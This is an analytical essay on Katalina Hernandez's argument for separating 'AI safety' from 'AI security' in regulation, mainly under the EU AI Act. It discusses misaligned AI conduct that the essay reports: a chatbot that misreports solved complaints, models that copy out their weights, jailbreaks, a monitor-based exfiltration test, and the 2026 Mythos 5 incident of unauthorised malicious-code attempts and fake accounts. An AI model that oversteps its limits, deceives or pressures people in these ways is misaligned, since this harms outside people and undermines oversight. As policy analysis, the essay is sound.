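# Katalina Hernandez on separating AI safety from AI security in regulatory language

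## Who is Katalina Hernandez, and what did she argue in 2025?

Katalina Hernandez is a lawyer who works on AI regulation. In April 2025 she argued that people who discuss AI policy often treat "AI safety" and "AI security" as one subject, and that this makes regulation worse. She uses "AI safety" to mean protecting people from what AI systems do, and "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from people who attack, steal or manipulate them. She was thinking mainly of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages until 2028.

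Hernandez published *For Policy's Sake* on 4 April 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. She seems to have been new there, since the earliest entry on her list of posts is a thread of short notes, "Musings from a Lawyer turned AI Safety researcher", that she opened a month earlier.

Hernandez introduced herself as a lawyer in AI governance at a large European corporation, which roughly means she helped the company keep its use of AI within the law. As independent research, she also gave feedback on regulatory initiatives of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. She said she had no background in machine learning, "which is precisely why I am here". On her profile, she lists earlier jobs in compliance, data privacy and AI governance at multinationals, startups and non-profits.

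By 2026 she had moved closer to the technical side as Head of Legal at EquiStamp, which runs AI safety evaluations. She now describes her method as reading frontier safety papers, reproducing their core claims and mapping them to concrete legal obligations. In 2025 she was still asking others to do the technical work. As she acknowledged, her job then put her in a good position to report how compliance and policy people talk, but a weaker one to judge whether engineers would recognise her categories.

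### The argument

The post is a six-minute read and much of it consists of lists. Taken out of the lists, the argument has four steps:

1. People in policy discussions blur AI safety and AI security.
2. The two fields protect different things.
3. Blurring them leads to misplaced legal duties.
4. Technical researchers should therefore help to fix the terms.

Her only evidence that people blur the terms is her own conversations, mostly with people in the EU and the UK. She reported "recurring confusion" in her work, and added in a reply under the post that most of the policymakers she had talked to had never heard of mechanistic interpretability (research into the internal workings of a model) and took alignment for "some sort of security ideal". She quoted no consultation paper or draft guideline that shows the confusion, but she could still be right, since someone in her position hears a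 lot that nobody publishes.

Her claim that the fields protect different things is nearly true by definition, once one accepts her definitions. The claim about misplaced duties is the one that matters for regulation, and she gave it less support than it needs. Her clearest example again came in a reply. She said a regulator may treat adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, purely as a security matter, when the purpose of the test may be to keep humans from harm. A company could then assign the task to its security team, which might look for data leaks and never check whether the model gives dangerous advice. But she named no company or regulator where this had happened.

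She also made a larger demand, that regulation explicitly incorporate and reward safety research, by which she meant alignment, interpretability and "control" (techniques that stop a model from producing harmful behaviour). She based this on the purpose of the AI Act, reasoning that a law meant to protect people from AI should support the research that does so. Separating "safety" from "security" would not achieve this by itself, since a legislator could use both words correctly and still not ask for any interpretability research. The two points connect only if lawmakers neglect safety research partly because they think security measures already cover it. Her remark about alignment as a "security ideal" suggests that she believed this, though she never argued for it directly.

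Hernandez invited correction as well as making an argument. Near the top of the post, her "main ask" was for readers with a technical background to say how they think people should use these terms. She called her framework simplified and listed the objections she expected, which were that the line between safety and security blurs in engineering practice, that the same teams often work on both, that rigid labels could push people into silos, and that another set of distinctions might add to the confusion. She did not try to rebut these objections, but defended the framework as a way to help policymakers and corporate risk staff decide who is responsible for what. She also wrote that "the last thing we need" is for policy to impose arbitrary distinctions.

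### Four technical terms

*Alignment* means making an AI system's objectives and behaviour match human intentions and values. Suppose a company trains a customer-service chatbot to close as many complaints as possible, and the chatbot learns to tell customers that their problem is solved when it isn't. The company wanted the problems solved, so the chatbot is misaligned, even though nobody has attacked it and it does what its training rewarded.

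*Interpretability* is research into how a model reaches its outputs. When a bank's model rejects a loan application, the bank may be able to list factors that seem to have counted, such as income and existing debt. An interpretability researcher wants to know whether those factors really drove the rejection, or whether the model relied on the applicant's postcode. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to answer this by examining the parts of the model that carried out the computation.

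In *adversarial testing*, people deliberately try to make a model fail in order to find its weak points. Before a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website, it might hire testers to coax dangerous dosage advice out of it, say by posing as nurses, which is safety work in Hernandez's sense. The same testers could use much the same techniques to try to extract other customers' records, which is security work. Because of this overlap, Hernandez chose adversarial testing as her example of something a regulator could misclassify.

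*Robustness* is a system's ability to keep working correctly in bad conditions. For example, a robust driver-assistance camera can still read a stop sign under snow. Some writers also use the word for resistance to deliberate attacks, such as a sticker put on the sign to fool the camera. Hernandez used the narrower phrase "adversarial robustness" for this resistance and counted it as security.

### What the EU AI Act regulates

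Hernandez quoted the Act's purpose only from the words "ensuring a high level of protection" onwards, which makes protecting people look like its only aim. In the full sentence, as given on the European Commission's *Article 1* page, the Act is also meant to make the EU's internal market work better, encourage the use of AI that people can trust and support innovation. The protective part does fit her reading. It calls for strong protection of health, safety and fundamental rights "against the harmful effects of AI systems", so the harm runs from AI systems to people, which is the direction she calls safety.

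The Act covers both models and systems. A model is the trained component, such as the language model behind a chatbot, and a system is the product built with it. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

For AI systems, the law bans a few practices and puts its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it belongs to a product that other EU safety law already covers. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. A system can also be high-risk because of its use, such as scoring exams, sorting CVs or deciding who gets a loan. The requirements include transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. They fall on the provider that develops the system and, to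 a lesser extent, on the organisation that deploys it. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page gives the example of a firm that develops a CV-screening tool and a bank that uses it.

A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. All providers of these models have some duties, and providers of the most capable ones, those "with systemic risk", have additional duties under Article 55, including model evaluation. A company that trains such a model and also sells a CV-screening tool built on it can face rules for both the model and the tool.

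### What applies in December 2026

When Hernandez wrote, the main high-risk rules were due on 2 August 2026. They did not start then. In July 2026 the EU's legislators amended the Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which goes by the name Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* takes the amendments into account and gives these dates:

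| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties such as those for AI-generated content; enforcement of the rules already in application, including those for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material; deadline for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 to mark their output |
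| 2 December 2027 | Rules for systems that are high-risk because of their use |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The deadlines in the last two rows were postponed. The deadline for systems in regulated products moved back a year from August 2027, and the deadline for the listed uses moved back sixteen months. A high-risk system already on the market before its deadline is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

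The split matters a good deal for Hernandez's argument because it divides the four provisions she discussed. Three of them (Articles 13 to 15, on transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity) belong to the high-risk rules, which do not yet bind anyone as of December 2026. The fourth, Article 55, has applied since August 2025, and the authorities have been able to enforce it since August 2026.

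The legislators gave missing standards as one of the main reasons for the delay, along with missing guidance and the late creation of national authorities. The AI Act had to wait for the standards because it depends heavily on these technical documents.

### How broad duties become checks

The Act's requirements are general. For instance, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent", a phrase Hernandez complained that the law leaves undefined. Engineers can't test a system against a requirement that vague. The EU's usual solution is a harmonised standard. The Commission asks the European standards bodies (here CEN and CENELEC) to write a technical standard for a legal requirement, then checks the result against the law. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows it then has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities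 assume that it meets the requirement the standard covers unless there is reason to think otherwise. Companies may comply in other ways, but then they have to show that they meet the requirement.

This has gone slowly. The Commission made its request in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard to gain legal effect, EN 18286, did so on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard sets requirements for how an organisation that provides AI systems defines, implements and maintains a quality management system. That is useful to a compliance department, but it does not settle how much of a model's internal workings anyone must be able to examine.

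The other standards were still in development in October 2026. One of them, *prEN 18282*, deals with cybersecurity. According to its iTeh Standards entry, it provides objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure adequately meets an objective concerning vulnerabilities. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, with publication listed for January 2027.

So technical committees largely decide what the Act's words mean in practice, and outsiders find it hard to follow their work. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If Hernandez is right that the terms are muddled, these committees are one place where the confusion could be written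 into requirements.

General-purpose models have no harmonised standards, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any. It instead points providers to the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document on how to meet their duties. Providers may rely on the Code to show compliance once the authorities have assessed it as adequate, but it carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard because it gives them no presumption of conformity.

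Providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk have to manage that risk, and Commitment 8 of the EU's GPAI Code of Practice covers who inside the company is responsible for doing so. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) goes through the commitment's three measures. The first requires a provider to define and allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The other two require it to give the people with these responsibilities enough money, staff, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture. The report adds a detailed checklist for the first measure, which turns a general duty to manage risk into items that a compliance officer can tick off. The provider must also record the allocation in a document that the Code calls a "Safety and Security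 Framework".

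## How does she define AI safety and AI security, and do the definitions hold?

In *For Policy’s Sake*, Hernandez described the two fields under matching headings, so they are easy to set side by side:

| | AI safety | AI security |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | AI systems behave in ways that avoid harm to humans, society or the environment | AI systems and their data withstand deliberate attack, unauthorised access, theft or manipulation |
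| What it protects | Human well-being, societal values, fundamental rights, the environment | The integrity of AI systems, their data, and intellectual property such as model weights |
| Role of humans | Beneficiaries | Potential attackers or malicious users |
| Core question | "Will this AI system unintentionally or intentionally harm me or others?" | "Can someone intentionally exploit, manipulate, or steal information from this AI system?" |
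| Techniques | Mechanistic interpretability; training on human ratings or on written principles; ways for people to supervise AI at scale | Training against attacks; watermarking models; checking inputs; encryption and other privacy techniques |
| Examples | Harmful medical or mental-health advice; cars that endanger pedestrians; amplification of extremist content; deceptive agents | Model theft; spoofing of facial recognition; jailbreaks; agents that copy themselves out |

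The safety column is very broad. It includes both a chatbot that gives poor mental-health advice and "potentially catastrophic societal risks". It also includes harm that an AI system causes on purpose, since Hernandez's core question contains the word "intentionally". In a reply under the post, she said she did not object to people using "safety" for existential risk (human extinction or something close to it), but that in regulation the word often means preventing tangible harm to people.

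The security column is narrower, and a company's information-security department would recognise everything in it except the last entry, agents that copy themselves out of the systems they run on.

### Two tests and six cases

Her definitions combine two tests. The origin test is whether the harm starts with the system's own behaviour or with an outside attacker. The protection test is whether people or the system need protecting. The two tests usually give the same answer, and Hernandez did not separate them. The sorting in the table below is therefore an inference from her wording, and only the last column contains what she wrote.

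| Case | Origin test | Protection test | Where Hernandez put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a model's weights | Security | Security | Security |
| A chatbot gives harmful mental-health advice | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| An attacker makes a self-driving car miss pedestrians | Security | Safety | A security failure that becomes a safety issue |
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot | Security | Either | Security |
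| A user misuses a chatbot without a jailbreak | Unclear | Safety | Unclear |
| A model copies itself out | Safety | Security, and perhaps safety too | Security |

The definitions clearly make the theft of a model's weights a security problem and bad advice from a model a safety problem. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Hernandez's own example of overlap is the self-driving car. She handles it sensibly by applying the labels in order, so that the attack on the system is a security problem and the injury the system then causes is a safety problem.

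In a jailbreak, a user tricks a model into ignoring its guardrails, the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. The attack comes from outside, so the origin test classifies it as a security problem. The result of the protection test depends on whether one considers the guardrail, which is part of the system, or the people it exists only to protect.

Misuse without a jailbreak fits neither of her definitions well. Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for a polite letter from a bank about an unpaid fee, and the chatbot writes it. Hernandez counted malicious users among the people security guards against, and "misuse or weaponization" among the results of failed security. But no security measure has failed, because the fraudster only asked. The letter is also hard to call a malfunction, since the chatbot is meant to write polite letters. The gap is awkward because this kind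 of misuse takes no technical skill.

A model that copies itself to another server is the clearest misfit under security, because Hernandez's heading for that category was "Protecting AI from Malicious Human Actors" and this case involves no malicious human. She also put deceptive behaviour by goal-directed agents under safety, so an agent that lies to its operator would be a safety problem, while one that copies itself would be a security problem. Her choice is understandable, since the access controls that stop a thief from taking the weights may also stop the model from sending them out. But those controls don't address why the model tried, which is a question for the people who trained it.

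Neither test alone reproduces her list, because she followed the origin test for jailbreaks and the protection test for self-copying. If she made the small change of moving self-copying to the safety column, the origin test would match all her other placements in the table, and only misuse without a jailbreak would still have no category.

### Her defence of a simple line

Hernandez expected objections about overlap and joint work, and gave the example of an engineer who also deals with alignment while making a model more robust. She conceded in a reply that the distinction "isn't clean in real-world ML work", but kept it because it had proved useful with policy teams who have to assign responsibility.

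This is a fair answer to the point about overlap. A hospital keeps separate plans for fires and break-ins, even though arson would call for both. The answer works less well for self-copying. The simplification is meant to assign responsibility, but under this label the problem goes to the staff who guard the weights and may leave out the staff who trained the model.

### Three other ways to draw the line

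Almost a year before Hernandez's post, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) separated her two tests in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, treating "objectives of protection" and "threat models" as different dimensions. On protection, they agree with her that safety prevents harm a system might do to its surroundings, and security protects the system from malicious outsiders. On threats, they say that security work assumes an adversary and safety work mostly does not, although adversaries increasingly matter for safety too. Because they separate the dimensions, they can describe a case like the self-driving car as a failure of a security objective that leads to a safety harm.

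They also say that training a model to refuse a plainly harmful request is safety work, while making sure it still refuses when the user tries to get around the refusal is security work. A chatbot that writes the fraudster's letter when simply asked has therefore failed on safety.

Qi and colleagues argue that a jailbreak is a security failure even if nobody can use the instructions it extracts, because the guardrail it breaks is a critical property of the system. They are responding to critics who see little danger in jailbreaks because the bomb-making instructions that people extract from models are naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues also expect the habit of defending the guardrail to help as models become more powerful.

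The threat model matters because it changes which loss engineers try to reduce. If nobody is attacking, they can estimate how often a fault will occur and train the system to reduce the average loss over a large set of typical situations. An attacker looks for the worst situation and causes it on purpose. A fault that would occur by accident once in a million uses may then occur every time, so security engineers try to reduce the largest loss an attacker can inflict. The two aims can conflict. For example, training a model on attacks, known as adversarial training, can make it harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary inputs.

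The paper supports Hernandez's general worry about loose wording, but she feared that safety would be overlooked when treated as part of security, and Qi and colleagues mainly describe the reverse. In one 2023 technical report on a language model, they found 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", none of them about AI security. They also cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already had a risk-management framework for medical devices but had to issue guidance in 2014 so that manufacturers would consider cybersecurity. Legislation followed in 2022. The FDA case is better evidence than anything in Hernandez's post that a vague duty can leave a gap, in this case in security.

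Qi and colleagues also give her some legal support. In the United States, a company that builds no guardrails could be liable for the harm its model causes. If the company followed best practice and users bypassed the guardrails anyway, a court might find that their actions broke the causal link between the company and the harm. Qi and colleagues stress that this area of law is unclear. Still, two victims with the same injury could have different claims depending on where the harm started, so lawyers have good reason to care about its origin.

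*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025), which appeared two months after Hernandez's post, distinguishes the two mainly by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes", and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. The paper gives the example of a message from Alice to Bob, which needs different defences against accidental and deliberate corruption. If noise on the line garbles the message, a checksum (a short number calculated from the message) will reveal the damage. An adversary who changes the message on purpose can recalculate the checksum, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

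In their medical example, an AI system that misreads an X-ray has a safety problem if the cause is a flaw in the image, and a security problem if someone poisoned its training data. The patient gets the wrong diagnosis in both cases, so the protection test could not separate them either.

The self-copying case is fairly easy to classify by intent. Lin and colleagues list only people or groups of people as adversaries, such as hackers, criminal organisations, states and insiders, so a model that copies itself out because its objectives are misaligned is a safety failure. The fraudster's letter is harder to classify. For chatbots, they put avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" under safety and preventing intentional misuse, such as producing disinformation, under security. The letter could fall under either, because the definitions don't specify whether the user's or the developer's intent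 counts.

Lin and colleagues want safety and security defined sharply but managed together. They recommend one risk-management framework, mixed teams, and testing for both kinds of weakness. They also note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, a scientific assessment with British government support, counts malicious use under safety. Policymakers who do the same can therefore cite an authoritative source.

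Both papers accept roughly the meaning of "safety" that Hernandez used, but Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) do not in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They work at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, and write mainly about military AI. They want to keep the definition that engineers of nuclear plants and aircraft use, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". They think the AI field has replaced this with talk of alignment and capabilities. Alignment is a poor substitute because the intended behaviour may itself be the hazard. If a delivery robot takes corners at full speed because its owner wants it to, it is aligned but could still hit someone.

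This criticism applies only partly to Hernandez. Her objective, avoiding harm to humans, society and the environment, is close to the engineers' meaning. But her list of concerns starts with alignment, her techniques come largely from AI research, and she has no notion of tolerable risk, whereas safety engineers work with thresholds. In the table that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, a safety function may fail at most 0.01% of the times it is needed at the strictest "safety integrity level", and up to 10% at the loosest. "Will this AI system harm me?" is the right sort of question, but a regulator also has to decide how much harm to tolerate, how often, and in what use.

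She would probably resist the full programme. In one reply she complained about shallow statements of AI risk derived from product-safety law, which she thinks ignores how unpredictable AI is. Khlaaf and Myers West think that the traditional methods do apply to AI, and that a developer who cannot name a specific use cannot show that a system is safe. Their approach seems better for a tool that sorts CVs, since someone can define a failure and count how many occur. A general-purpose model is harder, because nobody can list all its uses in advance. Khlaaf and Myers West would presumably answer that this is a reason to keep such models out of critical systems.

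### What governments call their institutes

On 14 February 2025, seven weeks before Hernandez published her post, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said in its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the new name reflects a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government was using "security" to refer to national security and crime, whereas Hernandez meant protecting AI systems from attack. The risks it listed mostly involve people using AI to harm others, and few require an attack on an AI system.

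The press release also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who announced the change, insisted that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) added that risks might come from malicious users and also "from the models themselves", a source of risk that falls under Hernandez's definition of safety.

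The institute's research fits his assurance. The institute, usually called UK AISI, studies alignment, control and societal resilience as well as cyber misuse. Its *Our Research Agenda* describes the staff as the largest government team for "AI safety and security research". They have built a benchmark of 50 tasks to find out whether an AI system could replicate itself across the internet. In one test, a model tries to smuggle out weights while doing a legitimate job, and a second model watches for signs of this. The institute puts this work under "Autonomous Systems", where it also studies misaligned behaviour and ways to control it. So the institute treats self-copying as a question about the model's own behaviour, despite having "security" in its name, while Hernandez, who wanted to keep safety separate, put it under security.

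This casts some doubt on her evidence of confusion. A British official who spoke of alignment as a "security ideal" in spring 2025 may just have been using the government's vocabulary. The terms were still mixed in November 2026, when the Security Institute warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

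In July 2026, the institute had a hard case of its own when AI agents it was testing for cyber skills took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the worst incident, the model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The institute said that no real-world harm resulted. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, notes that the testers had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it.

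The institute called this a security incident and then investigated it as an alignment failure. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

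This is a safety case by both of Hernandez's tests, since the model acted by itself and the targets were people outside the test. But UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) explains that the institute then had to both secure the test environment, so that a model can do no harm however it behaves, and find out why this model behaved as it did. A distinction like Hernandez's is more useful for dividing up that work than for deciding what kind of incident it was.

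In 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with neither "safety" nor "security" in the name. In German, *Sicherheit* means both. Qi and colleagues write that Chinese and Russian also use one word for both, and warn that countries negotiating over "AI safety" may misunderstand what the talks cover.

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create what the German press calls a *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026), the institute will address both safety and security, including how reliably an AI system works and how best to protect it from attacks and misuse. Wählisch calls it an AI Security Institute in English, while Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) use both words in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security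 Institute*.

The institute's start-up phase comes close to the separation Hernandez had in mind. According to Pralle and colleagues, the Federal Office for Information Security covers "security" and the Federal Network Agency covers "safety". The institute's long-term remit is still undecided. Germany's digital industry association wants it to concentrate on threats from the most advanced models to national security and technological sovereignty. Wählisch contrasts this with a broader remit that includes privacy, ethics and the use of AI at work. Some proposals would add loss of control, where AI systems escape human oversight. It is unclear which of the two authorities should handle a model that copies itself out of the system it runs on.

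## Does the EU AI Act confuse the two, and what harm would follow?

Hernandez described the harm most clearly when she summarized her post in her LessWrong thread, *Musings from a Lawyer turned AI Safety researcher (ShortForm)*. A provider might offer adversarial robustness tests as evidence that its system is safe, but in her view such tests only show that the provider has hardened the model against outsiders. The model could still harm ordinary users, and the provider would have met "the letter of the law" while bypassing its spirit.

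In an invented example, a company sells a chatbot that advises patients on their medicines. In testing, 40 of 100 attempts to trick it into giving dangerous advice succeed. After the company retrains the model, only 2 of 100 succeed. But the chatbot still gives a harmful answer in 3,000 of 100,000 ordinary sessions, the same as before, because these errors come from what the model learned about drug interactions.

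The company can truthfully report that it has cut successful attacks by 95%. But if there are 100 attacks alongside those 100,000 ordinary sessions, the total number of harmful answers falls from 3,040 to 3,002, a drop of just over 1%. If the retraining also made the chatbot less accurate on ordinary inputs, as adversarial training can, 39 extra harmful answers in those sessions would make the total higher than before.

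The result depends on how common attacks are and how much damage each one does. If a model could help someone build a weapon, one successful attack might matter more than thousands of poor answers. Hernandez also separates safety from security a little too sharply, since testers who try to trick a chatbot may find faults that ordinary users would encounter too. Still, her argument only requires that a model can score well against attackers and badly with everyone else, which is clearly possible.

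She also warned of the reverse mistake, in which a regulator treats tests meant to prevent human harm purely as security work.

The AI Act's wording determines whether it invites either mistake. *For Policy's Sake* quotes no provision that confuses safety with security. Hernandez cites four articles to show where safety matters, but her evidence of confusion comes from her experience in policy work.

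### Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Hernandez listed Article 15 among the provisions "relevant to AI Safety" and then, a few lines later, called its contents "the core AI Security obligations". Both descriptions are partly right, because different paragraphs of the article deal with accidents and attacks. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page divides them like this:

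| | Paragraph 4 | Paragraph 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system must withstand | Errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings | Attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit its vulnerabilities |
| Examples | Trouble caused by interaction with people or other systems; biased outputs that feed back into a system that keeps learning | Poisoned training data; inputs designed to cause a mistake; attacks on confidentiality |
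| Possible measures | Backups and fail-safe plans | Measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks |

Hernandez mentioned only what paragraph 5 covers. Paragraph 4 would have given her a good example of a law that already separates safety from security, since the paragraphs differ in whether there is an attacker. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read the article the same way in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, taking "robustness" in paragraph 4 to cover unintentional causes and "cybersecurity" in paragraph 5 to cover deliberate ones. On this reading, a provider that submits only attack tests has not shown that it complies with paragraph 4.

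Robustness is not quite the same as safety, though. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) finds that the many technical definitions of robustness share the idea of stable performance. A chatbot can be very stable and still give the same wrong advice about a drug interaction every day. The 3,000 harmful answers in the example therefore fall mainly under other duties. Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and Article 9 requires providers to identify and evaluate foreseeable risks, including risks to health. Article 9 is probably the rule for high-risk systems that comes closest to Hernandez's idea of safety, but she did not discuss it.

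The Act does mix accidents and attacks in Recital 27, which Hernandez didn't cite. Recitals introduce and explain the law without imposing duties. This one repeats a set of ethical principles, including "technical robustness and safety", which covers both kinds of problem. Nolte and colleagues regard the recital as a leftover.

People who turn the Act into tests have nevertheless adopted the phrase. The *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), which matches the Act's requirements with benchmarks for language models, places its Article 15 tests under this heading. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) places the whole article under it, including resistance to manipulation. A company using such a scheme could record an attack test result under a heading that contains the word "safety", much as Hernandez feared. But that result alone would not be enough under the 2025 scheme, which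 also includes stress tests and checks for drift (changes in the incoming data over time).

Other compliance tools treat the subjects separately. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* checklist has one yes/no item for reports on how the system performs in difficult or imperfect conditions and another for cybersecurity tests. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) lists lack of robustness and vulnerability to attack as separate risks.

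Lawyers and compliance staff use the terms more loosely. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses Article 15's term "robustness" to include resistance to deliberate attacks. *A view from Brussels* (2025), an IAPP column for privacy professionals, calls cybersecurity "one of the essential elements" for an AI system to be safe. This is true because an attacker can make a safe system dangerous. The harm Hernandez described would begin when someone treats cybersecurity as all there is to safety.

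### Articles 13 and 14: transparency and human oversight

Hernandez is right that Article 13 sets no threshold for "sufficiently transparent". But as the European Commission's *Article 13* page shows, it does require the system to be transparent enough for deployers (the organisations that use it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The article also lists what the instructions for use must contain, such as accuracy levels, known circumstances that may lead to risks and, where applicable, information that helps to explain the output.

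None of this requires interpretability research. A bank that uses a credit-scoring system needs to know what a score means, how often the system is wrong and for which applicants. The provider can find out most of this without examining the model's internals. Hernandez wanted Article 13 to go further. She feared that companies would satisfy it with "shallow explainability", using tools such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output. The engineering guide *Transparency and Provision of Information* recommends explainability techniques for several parts of the article, so companies may well take this route.

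She could have made a better argument from another word in Article 13, which requires the information in the instructions to be "correct". If the explanation tool points to an applicant's income when the model relied on the postcode, the bank can't interpret the output properly, and a provider that knew about the fault would find its instructions hard to defend. To discover the fault, someone would have to examine the model's workings or at least test the explanations against its behaviour. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* gives her some support, finding that Articles 13 and 14 implicitly address the risk that an AI system's output lacks interpretability.

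However, this disagreement is about how deep an explanation has to go. A regulator could separate safety from security perfectly and still accept a shallow explanation.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to notice unexpected behaviour, remain aware that they may rely on the system too much, override its output and stop it. The article does not mention alignment, but Hernandez argued that oversight needs it because the aim of oversight is to minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

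This is sensible advice for engineers, but it overstates what the law requires. Article 14 is meant for cases in which the system goes wrong, including when risks persist despite the Act's other requirements. A provider of a poorly aligned system could in principle comply, as long as overseers can catch and reverse the system's mistakes. That gets harder as systems act more independently. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human involvement. If nobody can watch each step, the outcome depends heavily on what the agent is trying to do, and Hernandez's case for alignment becomes stronger in practice.

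Her quotation about interpretation tools also differs from the official text. In her version, oversight measures "shall enable the oversight person" to interpret the output correctly. The official text requires this only "as appropriate and proportionate". It also refers to the interpretation tools and methods "available", so providers don't seem to have to invent new ones. But if interpretability researchers produce methods that work, those methods become available, and a provider may find it harder to justify ignoring them.

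### Article 55: the most capable general-purpose models

Hernandez gave Article 55 a single line, calling its model evaluation duties "also relevant", but the article supports her distinction better than that suggests. Point 1(a) requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to use adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act defines these risks by their effects on the EU market, including harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Point 1(d) separately requires providers to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

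The text therefore gives adversarial testing a purpose that Hernandez would call safety. A company that told its security team to test only for data leaks would probably fail to meet point 1(a).

Even so, Nolte and colleagues, who carefully separate accidents from attacks in Article 15, classify adversarial testing as cybersecurity. This is better evidence for Hernandez's worry than anything in her post, because specialists in this subject chose the classification she warned about. The recitals give them some support. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page presents adversarial testing as a means of both reducing systemic risks and ensuring cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page places "circumvention of safety measures", which would include jailbreaks, under cybersecurity. It also places accidental model leaks there, although these involve no attacker.

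Nolte and colleagues also point out that the Act doesn't require general-purpose models to be robust. Article 55 requires cybersecurity but has no equivalent of Article 15's paragraph on errors and faults. Suppose the harmful answers in the invented example come from a general-purpose model that the company's chatbot is built on. Under Article 55, the model's provider would have to deal with them only if they amounted to a systemic risk, and bad advice about drug interactions in one product might not. The company that sells the chatbot would still have its own duties if the chatbot counts as high-risk. Hernandez could have used this imbalance between the security and reliability requirements for general-purpose models.

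### Where the Act mentions alignment

In the same thread as her summary, Hernandez called the AI Act's mention of "alignment with human intent" a "major victory" for alignment researchers. As far as she knew, no earlier law or major regulatory text had mentioned alignment.

Hernandez quoted the phrase accurately from Recital 110, but she overstated its place in the text by calling it a "key focus area". The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists many risks that "international approaches" have identified, and problems of control relating to alignment appear there with weapons, cyber-attacks, discrimination and disinformation. A recital also requires nothing of companies by itself. The list includes models that copy themselves and treats this as a risk from the models, whereas Hernandez counted it as a security problem.

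She also wrote that the Act mentions alignment in technical documentation that developers "must make publicly available", but they don't have to publish this documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, providers of general-purpose models must give it to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises them) and to national authorities on request, and the authorities must keep it confidential. Providers must also give some information to companies that build on their models. The only document the article requires them to publish is a summary of the content they used for training. The Code of Practice encourages them to publish more but doesn't oblige them to, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

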